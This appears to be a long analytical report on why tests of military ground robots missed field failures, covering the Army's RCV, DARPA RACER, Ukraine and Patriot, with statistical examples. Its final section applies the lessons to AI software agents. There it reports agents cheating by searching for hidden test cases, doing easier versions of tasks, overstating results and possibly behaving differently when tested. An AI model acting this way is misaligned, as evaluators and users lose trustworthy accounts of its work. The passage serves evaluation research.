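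The U.S. Army's *Army engineers field-test robotic combat vehicle communications* (2021) describes engineers in New Jersey working on the radio links in April 2021, using a Humvee loaded with radio equipment. The second soldiers' experiment, at Fort Hood in Texas, was due to start by the end of 2021, but soldiers were still carrying it out in August 2022. The U.S. Army's *1–7 Cav Support Army Senior Leaders With Robotic Vehicles' Decision Making* (2022) calls it the largest ground robot experiment in the Army's history. The article reports that heat and dust pushed equipment and soldiers to their limits, but a count of the robots that stopped working would have been more useful.

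Independent reviewers published little to fill these gaps. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2024) covers 108 programmes but has no entry for the RCV, which is also missing from the list of Army programmes in DOT&E's *FY 2024 Annual Report* (2025). The RCV may have been left out because it was still at the prototype stage and GAO concentrates on the most expensive programmes. As a result, outsiders had little evidence for judging the RCV while the Army was deciding what to build.

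An independent operational test can produce much clearer results. In the initial operational test of the Infantry Squad Vehicle, a light crewed truck, a rifle company failed to avoid detection, ambushes and engagements in most of its missions, Breaking Defense reported from DOT&E's findings. The truck carried troops well enough in moderate conditions, so a driving demonstration would not have revealed the problems faced by a company that depended on it.

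### The halt in 2025

In June 2024 the Army assessed software for off-road driving. According to the Congressional Research Service, an official reported some progress but added that "industry is nowhere near where people think". The Army's own driving software, the Robotic Technology Kernel, was also behind. Even optimistic Army leaders conceded that the first robots would be fit only for limited types of mission.

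Companies complained that the Army was assembling a robot piece by piece, without a clear plan for choosing and integrating the radios and payloads. Army officials replied that relying on a single supplier for everything could leave them with the wrong system. Four companies were competing to build the vehicle. The Army planned to choose one around March 2025, decide on production in fiscal year 2027 and equip the first unit a year later.

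The Army stopped the RCV program in May 2025. Officials said they did not want to settle on one vendor and "pay almost $3 million per copy". That is 100 to 300 times the price of a Ukrainian ground robot, although the RCV was a far bigger vehicle. The price was also high for a design that began, in its Light version, as an expendable vehicle.

Two senior defence officials confirmed the cancellation in Defense Daily's *Army Ends ITEP, FTUAS, RCV Development, HAC-D Seeks Details On Planned Cuts*. The Congressional Research Service described it as a change of direction, since the Army still wanted combat robots and planned to reopen the competition. The two accounts differ mostly in wording. More importantly, nobody announced that the RCV had failed a test. The halt shows that the Army thought the robot cost too much for what it offered, and weak off-road driving probably reduced its value.

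### How self-driving software perceives open ground

Off-road vehicles can't rely on the lane markings, kerbs and detailed maps available to self-driving cars on roads, so their software has to work out which ground will bear the vehicle. It usually combines cameras with lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. The software divides the ground ahead into a grid and estimates the height, slope and roughness of each square. A neural network trained on labelled pictures estimates the material, such as grass, rock or mud. The software uses these estimates to score how difficult each square would be to cross, picks the route with the lowest total, and repeats the process several times a second.

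Each step can go wrong, because the sensors measure reflected light and the vehicle needs to know what is solid.

| Terrain | What the sensors register | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Tall grass | Laser reflections from the blades, at the height of a low wall | Stopping for something soft, or driving over a rock hidden inside it |
| Water | Few laser reflections, and a mirror image of the sky or trees | Taking a puddle for a hole, or a deep pool for flat ground |
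| Dust | Laser reflections from particles in the air | Braking for a wall that isn't there, or missing a real obstacle behind the cloud |
| Ditch | Almost nothing until the vehicle is close | Driving in |

Tuning the software does not remove these errors, because a vehicle set cautiously enough to avoid every hidden rock will also stop for harmless grass. Radar helps with dust because it passes through more easily than laser light, but it gives a coarser picture.

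Ditches are especially difficult because of simple geometry. Suppose the sensor is 2 metres above the ground and a ditch is 1 metre wide. The near edge hides everything except the top of the far wall, and the height of the visible strip is:

1 m × (2 m ÷ distance to the ditch)

The vehicle needs to see that strip in time to stop. If it takes one second to react and brakes on dirt at 4 metres per second squared, the stopping distances at 20 and 30 miles per hour (8.9 and 13.4 metres per second) are:

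8.9 + 8.9² ÷ (2 × 4) ≈ 19 m

13.4 + 13.4² ÷ (2 × 4) ≈ 36 m

The visible strip of the ditch is about 11 centimetres high at 19 metres and about 6 centimetres high at 36 metres. Driving 50% faster therefore leaves the software about half as much of the ditch to recognise, and a few tufts of grass along the edge could hide it completely. A boulder a metre high would be in full view at both distances.

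### DARPA's RACER trials

The most ambitious American attempt to solve this problem is RACER (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency), a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA gave research teams the same type of off-road buggy, with the same sensors and computers, and each team wrote its own driving software, so differences in performance would come mainly from the software.

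In March and April 2022, teams from Carnegie Mellon University, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the University of Washington tested their software in the desert at Fort Irwin, California. DARPA reported more than 40 autonomous runs of about 2 miles each, with top speeds just under 20 miles per hour. The hardest part was recognising and avoiding obstacles at higher speeds, as one would expect from the ditch calculation.

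In late 2023 the two teams still in the programme, from NASA's laboratory and the University of Washington, moved to military land in Texas with trees, bushes, ditches and creek crossings. The buggies, now with nobody on board, made more than 30 runs of 3 to 10 miles, covered over 150 miles and reached 30 miles per hour. The average run was therefore about 5 miles, two and a half times as long as at Fort Irwin, on ground with far more vegetation.

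This is real progress, but those headline figures leave out how often a person had to step in. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a vehicle needs help on average once every 10 miles, at random. Its chance of finishing a 10-mile run without help is:

e^(−10/10) ≈ 37 percent

An engineer at a test site can drive out and free a stuck buggy without the danger that recovery teams face in Ukraine. DARPA's top speeds also don't show the average speed, because a vehicle that reaches 30 miles per hour on a straight may move very slowly through a creek bed.

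The Army official's pessimistic remark about industry came only months after the Texas runs, but it doesn't necessarily contradict their results. Two expert research teams had made buggies drive themselves over difficult ground. The Army needed software that companies could supply, that ordinary soldiers could use, and that would work on a much heavier vehicle. DARPA had already begun to address the weight problem by adding 12-ton tracked vehicles to the programme.

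### The xTech competition of March 2026

After the halt, the Army looked for robots that were closer to finished products and was prepared to drop recent projects. In December 2025 its chief technology officer, Alex Miller, talked of stopping things that no longer made sense, "even if they're new" (Breaking Defense, *Possible cuts loom as Army streamlines ground vehicle autonomy efforts*, 2025). A new office, Mission Autonomy, promises "acquisition in reverse", starting from a battlefield problem and writing the requirements alongside companies' proposed solutions. Bidochko reports that at the office's launch in Detroit, someone with years of experience in Army robotics asked whether this was just another reset.

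The U.S. Army used a competition, xTech|Edge Strike: Ground, to look for finished products. Companies had from 19 December 2025 to 7 January 2026 to submit a four-page paper and a five-minute video, according to the Army's *Army Seeks Novel Autonomous Ground and Launched Effects Solutions*. Their technology had to be at readiness level 6 or higher on a nine-level scale, meaning a prototype had already worked in a relevant environment. The finalists then brought their vehicles to a training area in Bavaria for a live event from 3 to 13 March. *2CR Tests Cutting Edge Robotic Tech During xTech|Edge* (Saldivar, 2026) describes how soldiers of the 2nd Cavalry Regiment put the vehicles through a series of infantry tasks.

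Using soldiers was an improvement on a company demonstration. But James Chaney, in a draft white paper from the same month on the competition, found that abilities which had looked mature in demonstrations got worse once terrain, users and integration affected them, and that vendors had optimised for the event.

Each of his three factors is easy to explain. New terrain brings the perception errors described above, and a network trained on Californian desert may have had little training data from wet German forest. Soldiers new to a robot do not know which controls its engineers avoid using. Integration means making the robot work with the unit's own radios, maps and batteries, which a company does not have to do when it brings its own equipment to a demonstration.

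Companies could optimise for the event without cheating. They had about eight weeks between the deadline for papers and the live event. A small company would sensibly use that time to practise the tasks it expected and leave other faults for later, and a robot tuned this way could beat a better all-round machine. Companies also had a commercial incentive to do this. ABRIS DG, whose UNEX was one of five winners, gained access to a 10-year contract on an Army marketplace, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. Army awards XTech win to ABRIS DG unmanned support vehicle*. The company now has a way to sell to the Army, which is worth a lot even without a guaranteed order.

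Chaney's paper is a draft about a single competition, so it would be weak evidence on its own, but Ukrainian units report the same pattern with robots that did well in trials. Organisers could make it harder for companies to optimise their robots for the event by keeping the route secret, changing the tasks between runs and letting soldiers keep the robots for a month. This would cost more than a ten-day event, and some companies would stay away.

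### What Directive 3000.09 requires of tests

Competitions like this one help the Army choose what to look at. The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, may require much more before an armed robot goes into service. The Pentagon was due to revise the directive by 3 September 2026, but it is unclear whether it did.

The 2023 version requires realistic developmental and operational tests of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Testers have to check that the weapon works as expected against an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must also keep each attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or request more input from the operator. If engineers change the system after its initial operational test, testers have to repeat earlier software checks to see whether the change damaged a safety feature. They also have to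 test any new operating state the change gives the weapon.

Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defence can waive this if there is an urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, so an RCV that drove itself but fired only at targets chosen by a soldier would not have needed this review, even though its software was weakest at driving.

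The directive sets no maximum error rate and no minimum number of trials. Those numbers matter, because showing that errors are rare takes a lot of testing. To be 95 percent confident that a weapon picks a wrong target less than once in 1,000 engagements, testers would need about 3,000 engagements without a single mistake:

0.999^3,000 ≈ 5 percent

No army will stage 3,000 realistic engagements for one robot, so most would have to be simulated. DOT&E's 2024 report calls for checking simulations against live data, so some testing would still have to be live. In December 2024, the office issued the Pentagon's first manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, which it described as only a starting point.

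### The cuts at the test office

Five months later, in the month the Army halted the RCV, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink from 94 staff to 46: 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He also ended its contractor support. Hegseth said the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

In September 2024 the office had been overseeing 265 systems. If that number stayed the same, the workload per person would have doubled:

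265 ÷ 94 ≈ 3 systems each

265 ÷ 46 ≈ 6 systems each

The armed services' own test agencies carry out most operational testing, so the cuts did not end it. DOT&E approves their plans and reports independently to Congress and the defence secretary. In the 2024 financial year it approved 65 test plans and published 47 reports. With half the staff, it can oversee fewer systems or examine each one less closely. Either would make it easier to overlook a plan like the one that tested only a single Patriot battery at a time.

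Raymond O'Toole, then the acting director, wrote in the 2024 report that the need for testing was not shrinking and might be growing. He had an interest in defending his office, but the Pentagon was also buying more software that changes after delivery, and each change requires more testing.

### Prototypes in units, or independent tests first

Army officials defended the RCV's unfinished software by arguing that the only way to make the programme work was to field it and see what happened. This is a good argument, because soldiers find faults that specifications don't cover, and they can't develop tactics for a robot they have never had, as Quinn complained about SWORDS. GAO's 2024 assessment also found that leading companies deliver complex products quickly by repeating cycles of design, development and production, whereas many Pentagon programmes still follow one long sequence. Ukraine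 improves its robots much as those companies do, although it finds the faults in combat and has little choice about the risk.

The case for testing first is that an army is a poor judge of a programme it wants to succeed, and that a crew's workarounds can make a weak robot look usable. Starting early hasn't reliably saved time either. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that some programmes on the Pentagon's five-year rapid pathway, which the RCV had also used, began with technologies that weren't ready. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026) reports that programmes on that pathway keep missing their deadlines because immature technologies need more work.

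The RCV's history suggests that at least its autonomous off-road driving should have been independently tested earlier. The plan for one soldier to control several robots depended on it, and the old M113s at Fort Carson would have been enough for a test, without a gun or a finished vehicle. If outsiders had measured in 2020 how far the software could drive between interventions, the Army might have known four years sooner how much work remained, and could have designed a cheaper teleoperated robot in the meantime.

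Soldiers could still have had prototypes at the same time, since a platoon can learn a good deal about radios, recovery and where to walk from a robot with an unloaded gun. If the robot gets stuck, the platoon loses an afternoon and will probably report the problem. The argument for waiting is much stronger once software helps to choose targets, because a fault may stay hidden through thousands of correct choices until the software picks a wrong target.

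## What the cases share and why tests missed it

All the cases except the US Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle, which never reached combat, have field results to compare with their trials. The table also includes two weapons that were not robots, the Oerlikon gun and the Patriot.

| Case | Autonomy | What failed | Conditions in tests | Conditions in use | Workaround | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
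| SWORDS, Iraq, 2007–08 | Teleoperated | Uncommanded movement, before deployment by the maker's account | Heat, vibration, slopes, mock towns | Fixed guard posts | Sandbags on the chassis | Fair: Army and maker agree on the fault but not the details |
| Oerlikon gun, Lohatla, 2007 | None that day (manual mode) | Uncommanded swing after a pin broke | Same exercise two days earlier | Exercise, just after a repair | None reported | Fair: the full inquiry report is unpublished |
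| Uran-9, Syria | Teleoperated | Lost link, sensors, cannon, running gear | Open range | Low-rise buildings | None reported | Good on faults, poor on rates |
| Kurier, Ukraine | Teleoperated | Lost link, breakdowns | Unpublished | Low-lying ground, without Starlink | Relays, cable, soldiers driving on board | Fair: Russian documents, selected by a Ukrainian newspaper |
| Ukrainian supply robots | Nearly all teleoperated | Lost link, mud, drone strikes | Control ranges of 2–5 km | Routes of 15–20 km | Several links, relay aircraft, recovery robots | Good on kinds of failure, poor on rates |
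| Ukrainian armed robots | Teleoperated, but unclear near Lyman | Attack by 28 robots near Lyman, causes unclear | Rehearsals, and a makers' trial of 6–7 km | Guard duty, and attacks of up to 20 km | Servicing behind the line | Poor: mostly units' accounts of successes |
| Patriot, Iraq, 2003 | Software classified targets; a crew fired once, the system once | Mistaken perception | One battery at a time | 60 fire units, 41,000 friendly flights | Launchers on standby | Good: official inquiries |
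| Robotic Combat Vehicle, 2020–25 | Teleoperated, with some target-finding software | Link range in forest, off-road self-driving | US training areas | Never in combat | None reported | Fair: official accounts with few measurements |

### Links, terrain and people

Control links failed in every case where a robot had to drive away from its operator. The Uran-9's link reached only 300 to 500 metres among low buildings, the Kurier lost its signal in dips in the ground, and the US Army's stand-in robots had trouble staying connected out to 2,000 metres in dense forest. All of these robots were teleoperated, so they could do almost nothing without a link. Jamming made the problem worse in Ukraine, but hills, walls and trees often broke the link even without jamming.

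Civilian robots have the same trouble. *Lessons from the Field* (2026) describes a ground robot that probably helped prevent serious damage in an industrial emergency. Even so, the paper's main advice is about robust hardware, reliable communication and thorough mission records.

A robot that drives itself depends less on the link, but the ground then causes more of its failures. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) sorts 67 losses of balance by a two-wheeled robot riding trails without a human driver. The robot left the track in 23 cases, slipped on dry gravel in 20, and hit roots, thin trunks or other narrow obstacles in 14, which together make up 85 percent of the total. Speed added to the problem because the robot leaned back to stay stable when it went fast. This tilted its range sensor upwards, so it measured less of the ground when it needed more warning. A tracked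 robot would not fall over so easily, but its sensors can miss the ground in similar ways.

*Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments* (2025) reports that a ground robot working with an aerial drone spent nearly 90 percent of its time in autonomous mode. Two missions still failed because of lost communication and errors in the robot's estimate of its own position. Leaves blowing around the laser sensor caused one such error.

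The systems in the table also depended heavily on people. Ukrainian crews needed drone pilots, mechanics and sometimes soldiers who would walk out to a stranded robot. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the Patriot's developers assumed operators would make up for the software's known classification errors, and that nobody tested this assumption. Hawley also says the crew had less than ten seconds to decide whether to fire on the Tornado, whereas the British board of inquiry put the time at about a minute. If Hawley is right, the crew had almost no chance of catching the error.

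### What the record rarely shows

Uncommanded movement made SWORDS notorious, but it is rarely reported. Besides SWORDS, the clearest case is the gun at Lohatla, which was in manual mode. Accounts from Ukraine mostly describe robots that stopped when they should have moved. The ministry adviser Serhii Beskrestnov mentions an "uncontrolled state" after a lost link but doesn't say how often it occurs. Uncommanded movements may be underreported, because crews have little reason to report a robot that lurches in an empty field and harms nobody.

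One of the three SWORDS incidents was also less of a breakdown than it first appeared. Gizmodo, summarising a Danger Room report, wrote that a burnt-out motor had let the robot slide down a hill. The Danger Room report, *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)* (2008), quotes the maker's spokeswoman as saying that the robot had been running on a 45-degree hill for two and a half hours. She said the robot shut off its motor when the motor began to overheat, and then slid. A 45-degree hill has a slope of 100 percent, far steeper than the 40 percent in the Army's published results. If she was right, the shutdown protected the motor as intended.

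Mistakes by robots that choose their own targets are almost undocumented, mainly because so few robots have done so in combat. Such mistakes would also be harder to discover than the Patriot's were.

### Field failures in the early 2000s

Some of the most careful public counts of ground robot failures are about twenty years old and come from Jennifer Carlson and Robin Murphy of the University of South Florida. *Reliability analysis of mobile robots* (Carlson and Murphy, 2003) covered 13 robots over two years. *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures* (Carlson, Murphy and Nelson, 2004) extended this to 15 robots over three years. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combined ten studies: the rescue work at the World Trade Center, the regular use of 13 robots, and eight field tests by an Army test office at Fort Leonard Wood.

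| Paper | Sample | Mean time between failures | Share of time fit for use | Main sources of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 13 robots, 7 models | 8 hours | Under 50% | Platform 42%, control system 29% |
| 2004 | 15 robots, 7 models | 24 hours | 54% | Control system 32%, then the mechanical platform |
| 2005 | 15 models, 10 studies | 6 to 20 hours | Not stated in the summary | Effectors 50% in one study, control system 54% in another |

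Effectors are the parts that act on the surroundings, such as tracks and arms. The three samples overlap, so they are not independent evidence. The 2004 paper extended earlier work, and the 13 robots in the 2005 paper are almost certainly those from 2003. According to Carlson's *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (2004), the range of 6 to 20 hours also depends on what each study counted as a failure. Carlson and colleagues warn that the times varied too widely for their averages to predict future failures.

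The causes they found include unstable control systems, short wireless range, too little bandwidth for video, and platforms designed for a narrow range of conditions. Carlson adds that the chassis and effectors had also been tested for only a narrow range of conditions, and that wireless range was a particular problem in towns. Fourteen years later, Russian researchers reported much the same problems with the Uran-9.

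The main difference is that nobody was attacking these robots. People drove the ones at the World Trade Center remotely, so autonomy does not explain their failures either. Control systems also caused a larger share of the failures than recent war reports would suggest. Onboard computers may have improved, but some of the lost links reported in Syria and Ukraine may also have been computer faults, because an operator whose picture freezes cannot easily tell a crashed computer from a lost signal.

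Repairs were also easier during testing. Carlson found that in one group of studies, technicians could repair two-thirds of the failures on site, while in another study, 94 percent of failures stopped the robot's task until someone repaired it. A technician at a test site can simply walk over to the robot, but near Pokrovsk the same repair may require a soldier to walk several kilometres under Russian drones.

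Newer figures of this kind are scarce. *Results of the Survey* (2017), which asked people in robotics about failures, notes that actual failure rates are rarely available. Some respondents counted idle hours as operating time, against the instructions, which made their robots look more reliable. The survey left the environment off its list of causes because it is not a defect in the robot. Respondents added it anyway, and it made up 8 of the 13 additional causes they named. An engineer may reasonably exclude mud from a list of defects, but a unit waiting for ammunition has to count a robot stuck in mud as a failure.

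The Lowy Institute reports one useful measure of how hard a robot works in Ukraine. A soldier said that a single Termit supply robot spent 88.5 hours on the move in a month, over 18 trips. If it had failed once every 24 hours, like the robots in the 2004 paper, it would have broken down about four times:

88.5 ÷ 24 ≈ 3.7

The institute gives no count of breakdowns. The soldier may also have picked a robot that had an unusually good month.

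### Rare failures

The next three calculations show how careful testers can still get a misleading result. The failure rates used are hypothetical.

Suppose that a robot completes 100 trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)^100. The highest rate that still gives the robot a 5 percent chance of passing every trial is:

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 percent

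This is the upper limit of a 95 percent confidence range. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a shortcut for surgeons who have not yet had a particular complication. After n cases without one, the limit is 3/n, provided that n is more than 30. In August 2026, Ukrainian robots completed about 25,000 missions. At that scale, the limit allows for:

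25,000 × 3 percent = 750 failures a month

The true number could also be zero, because a robot that never fails and one that fails hundreds of times a month across a large fleet could both pass all 100 trials. A single failure in those trials would raise the limit only to about 4.7 percent.

The number of failures depends on the size of the fleet as much as on the failure rate. United24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robot Army Has Already Completed 50,000 Battlefield Missions This Year* (2026) reports more than 14,000 missions in May. The same test result would have allowed for up to 420 failures in 14,000 missions. If robots ran many more missions in August than in May, commanders would see many more failures even if the robots were just as reliable.

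Ukraine's own missions might seem to provide all the trials anyone could need. But a Ukrainian commander told ArmyInform that around 150 different models are in use, Euromaidan Press reports. If August's missions had been spread evenly among them, each model would have made:

25,000 ÷ 150 ≈ 167 missions

A month without a failure would then give a limit of 3/167, or about 1.8 percent for each model. That is lower than the limit from 100 trials but still far from proof that a dangerous fault is rare. Soldiers also modify their robots. *Certified Control* (2021) argues that changing a self-driving car's code invalidates the statistical evidence from its earlier miles. A new antenna bracket may not invalidate the evidence from a robot's earlier use, but a new radio or new driving software could.

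Makers of self-driving cars have a much harder version of this problem because they want to show that deaths are rare. *Certified Control* cites a figure of 275 million miles that a self-driving car must drive without a death to give 95 percent confidence that it is safer than a human driver. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) gives an example in which 69 million miles are enough, because its method also counts justified confidence from before the road test. An army could likewise run fewer trials if it had sound evidence from design reviews and component tests.

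The calculation assumes that every trial carries the same risk, that one failure does not make another more likely, and that testers notice every failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines software that decides when a self-driving car must intervene. Successive decisions can affect each other, so the paper calls the assumption of independence "only approximate, at best". It also shows that logs without enough detail can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when analysts try to use them cautiously. A log that records a failure but not its type does not show whether the software raised a false alarm or missed a real danger. A robot crew's log that says only "not delivered" has the same weakness, because it does not show whether mud or jamming caused the failure.

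An adaptive enemy makes failures happen together. Many Ukrainian robots rely on Starlink, so a jammer that works against one may work against all those in the area. If Russia blocked every robot's link for a single day, the number of missions lost would be:

25,000 ÷ 30 ≈ 830

That is more than the 750 the test result allowed for in a whole month. Trials held before the jammer existed would not have revealed this risk, however many were run.

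### Mixed conditions

Suppose that a robot fails on 1 percent of missions in open ground and 40 percent in towns. If testers hold 95 percent of their trials in the open and 5 percent in towns, they can expect to measure:

(0.95 × 1%) + (0.05 × 40%) ≈ 3 percent

A unit that sends 20 percent of its missions across open ground and 80 percent into towns can expect:

(0.20 × 1%) + (0.80 × 40%) ≈ 32 percent

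The failure rate is more than ten times as high, although the robot is no worse in either kind of terrain.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates the same effect with software that recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. A tester who uses mostly cat pictures measures 94 percent accuracy, while another who uses mostly dog pictures measures 86 percent. At Germany's actual ratio of about four cats to three dogs, accuracy would be 90.7 percent. Either tester could have found this figure by weighting the cat and dog results to match that ratio.

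Weighting works only if the testers have enough results for each condition. In the 95/5 mix, 100 trials would include only five in towns. A robot that fails 40 percent of the time there could still pass all five:

0.6^5 ≈ 8 percent

In that case, weighting would make towns look perfectly safe.

The Uran-9 is an example of a poor mix of test terrain. Its test video showed a large open field, but the robot later had to work among buildings. Bidochko writes that Ukrainian robots that perform well on test ranges often encounter their hardest terrain for the first time in combat, and that a vehicle suited to towns may fail in dense woodland. Holding every trial in a town would therefore also be a mistake. SWORDS, by contrast, faced harder conditions in testing than in deployment. The Army tested the robots on slopes and in mock towns, then left them standing behind sandbags, so an uneventful deployment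 revealed little about how they would have coped on patrol.

The mix of targets mattered more than the terrain for the Patriot. In 2003 there were thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile, and the Defense Science Board called the system's software, displays and operating procedures "a poor match to the conditions".

The robot calculation is based on the assumptions that terrain alone determines the failure rate, that a mock town is as difficult as a real one, and that planners know where the robots will go. In practice, conditions also combine, so a robot that copes with rain in a field and with a dry street may still lose its way among wet rubble at night. Testing each condition separately would not reveal this problem.

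An adaptive enemy can change the mix without improving any of its weapons. Russian drones over the open roads push Ukrainian crews behind houses and tree lines, so more missions take place in the conditions with the higher failure rate. The enemy can also make the easy ground harder. If drones raised the failure rate in the open from 1 to 30 percent, the unit's overall rate would be:

(0.20 × 30%) + (0.80 × 40%) = 38 percent

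Moving missions back to open ground would no longer help much, and the old test results would be useless for choosing a route.

### Duration

A short demonstration gives faults little time to appear. Suppose that a robot loses its link at random, on average once every two hours. The chance of driving for t hours without a loss is e^(−t/2). A ten-minute demonstration lasts one-sixth of an hour, so its chance of running without an interruption is:

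e^(−(1/6)/2) ≈ 92 percent

A 40-kilometre round trip at 15 kilometres an hour takes 2 hours and 40 minutes. Its chance is:

e^(−2.67/2) ≈ 26 percent

Ukrainian trips can be longer still. The Termit's 18 trips averaged almost five hours, and a five-hour trip would have about an 8 percent chance of never losing the link. The audience at the demonstration would probably not see the link drop, even though the crew should expect it to drop on the supply run.

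An interruption is not necessarily a failed mission. If nine out of ten losses end quickly and the tenth strands the robot, losses that end the mission occur only once every 20 hours. The chance of completing the round trip is then:

e^(−2.67/20) ≈ 88 percent

The difference between 26 and 88 percent shows why a test report should give the length and consequences of each interruption as well as the total number.

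The calculation also assumes that losses are equally likely at every moment. *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025) partly supports this. When the robots surveyed forests autonomously, a safety operator's interventions roughly followed a Poisson distribution, as random events at a steady average rate do, but they were concentrated in some parts of the missions. These were interventions rather than lost links, but links in Ukraine are probably uneven too, because trees and buildings block the signal in particular places. A robot that never loses its link in an open-field demonstration might therefore lose it on every supply run through a belt of trees.

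If losses were random, sixteen ten-minute runs would give the same total exposure as one round trip, and the chance of completing them all without a loss would also be about 26 percent. But short runs are not equivalent to a long one for faults that build up over time. The SWORDS motor overheated after two and a half hours on the hill. Fifteen ten-minute runs add up to the same time, but the motor could have cooled between them. Short runs can easily miss mud in the tracks and a draining battery for the same reason.

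Long missions also give the enemy more time to respond. A Russian drone pilot who spots a robot after half an hour can call in others, so the second hour may be much more dangerous than the first. If the robot uses the same road every night, the Russians may already be waiting for it. An average loss rate from peacetime trials, or from the first week of a new route, can't account for these risks. Shorter trips would help, but crews cannot shorten the route to a position 20 kilometres away.

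### More trials or different ones

More trials of the same kind help with faults that are rare, random and possible under the test conditions, such as a cracked solder joint. Finding one may take more robots as well as more hours, because the joint may be weak in only one robot. Repeated runs can also measure how often a link drops on a particular route. But demonstrating a failure rate thirty times lower takes about thirty times as many trials without a failure.

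When test conditions differ widely from the battlefield, the trials need to change. More laps of an open field would not have shown how far the Uran-9 could go among buildings, and repeating the Army's Patriot test with one battery would not have revealed interference between several. A robot that must drive for five hours needs five-hour trials, including some in the mud, towns or woods where its users expect to work.

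Trials that depend on people need suitably trained crews, and are fairest when those crews have the training that ordinary units will receive. Hawley describes a 2006 operational test of new Patriot software in which the Army had put crews through their training events without bringing them to the required standard. Friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still frequent in the test, but the crews' poor training made it harder to judge how much the new software and command arrangements had helped.

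Testing against an adaptive enemy requires an opposing team that is free to change its methods. The team could watch a robot complete a route, spend a week looking for a weakness and then try to stop the next run. Testers would record how much performance fell and how long the robot's crew took to recover. Recovery time may be the more useful measure, because no opposing team can think of everything a real enemy will try. A unit can cope with a surprise if fitting a different radio takes a day, but if the change requires a new contract, the robot may be useless for months.

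Such results would still go out of date, since what Ukrainian units need from a robot can change more than once before it reaches them. The number of units using ground robots also rose from 117 to 230 between January and May 2026, according to United24 Media, which means many crews were new. An army in this position has to keep testing after delivery and should date every claim about reliability.

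Testers or engineers already knew about some of the faults, such as the Uran-9's unstabilised cannon and the Patriot's misclassification of aircraft, so another trial was not needed to find them. Hawley found that Army programmes often dismissed problems with operators' performance as training issues to fix later, and that most of these problems never received attention. After the 2006 test, the request to release the new Patriot software still contained what Hawley calls the usual "all is well with the system" comments.

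## What the record implies for testing software agents

A software agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on computers with little human direction. A coding agent, for example, may read a bug report, change the program, run its tests and submit the result for review. Software agents depend on tools, passwords and network connections much as a robot depends on its control link. But they have far more autonomy than SWORDS or the Uran-9 had, because they choose their own steps and their users may look only at the result. Their own decisions often cause their failures, which was rarely true of the robots.

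Even so, the robots' failures suggest ways to test such agents, and evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports most of these practices. The comparison between robots and software agents is weakest where software is easy to copy and repair, and where a model may recognise a test and behave differently.

### Tasks that resemble real use

Russia demonstrated the Uran-9 on an open range and then sent it to work among buildings. A company makes the same mistake if it tests an agent on tidy programming exercises and then puts it to work on an old, badly documented system. The company would do better to draw test tasks from what users ask for and report the results for each kind of task separately.

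OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) measures how unevenly coding agents perform for the company's own researchers, who use them every day. The agents' estimated success rate without human help was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). At those rates, agents would succeed at about 68 percent of their jobs if a team assigned four monitoring jobs for every coding job of this kind, and about 36 percent if the mix were reversed.

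Between March and October 2026, the share of tasks the agents completed also rose, from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assigned. People who learn what an agent does well will give it more of that work, which raises its success rate even if the agent stays the same. Ukrainian crews raise their robots' success rates in the same way when they wait for good conditions before sending them out.

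A test can also be easier than real use because it contains the answers. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a task with information it would not have had in the situation the test imitates. Some agents cheat more actively. The *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found cheating, such as searching for hidden test cases, in at least 16 percent of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more.

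METR also found, as earlier studies had, that agents did worse on real work than their benchmark scores suggested. They made critical errors, did easier versions of the task and overstated their results, especially on work where they could not improve a score step by step. A tester who checks only the final score will miss most of this. NIST (2025) encourages evaluators to read transcripts of what agents did and to tell others about any cheating they find.

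### Repeated runs and small changes

A robot filmed reaching a trench once may fail on the next three trips. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 AI models for the same weakness. It used 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, each with an original and three close variants that change details such as the names or the layout. Each model answered every question six times, each time in a single reply and without tools.

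The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would get all four questions in a group right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 86 percent. If every answer had an independent 97 percent chance of being right, the result would have been much worse:

0.97^16 ≈ 61 percent

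The real figure is higher because the errors cluster on particular questions. A model that always fails one question spoils only one group, whereas the same number of errors scattered at random would spoil many. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

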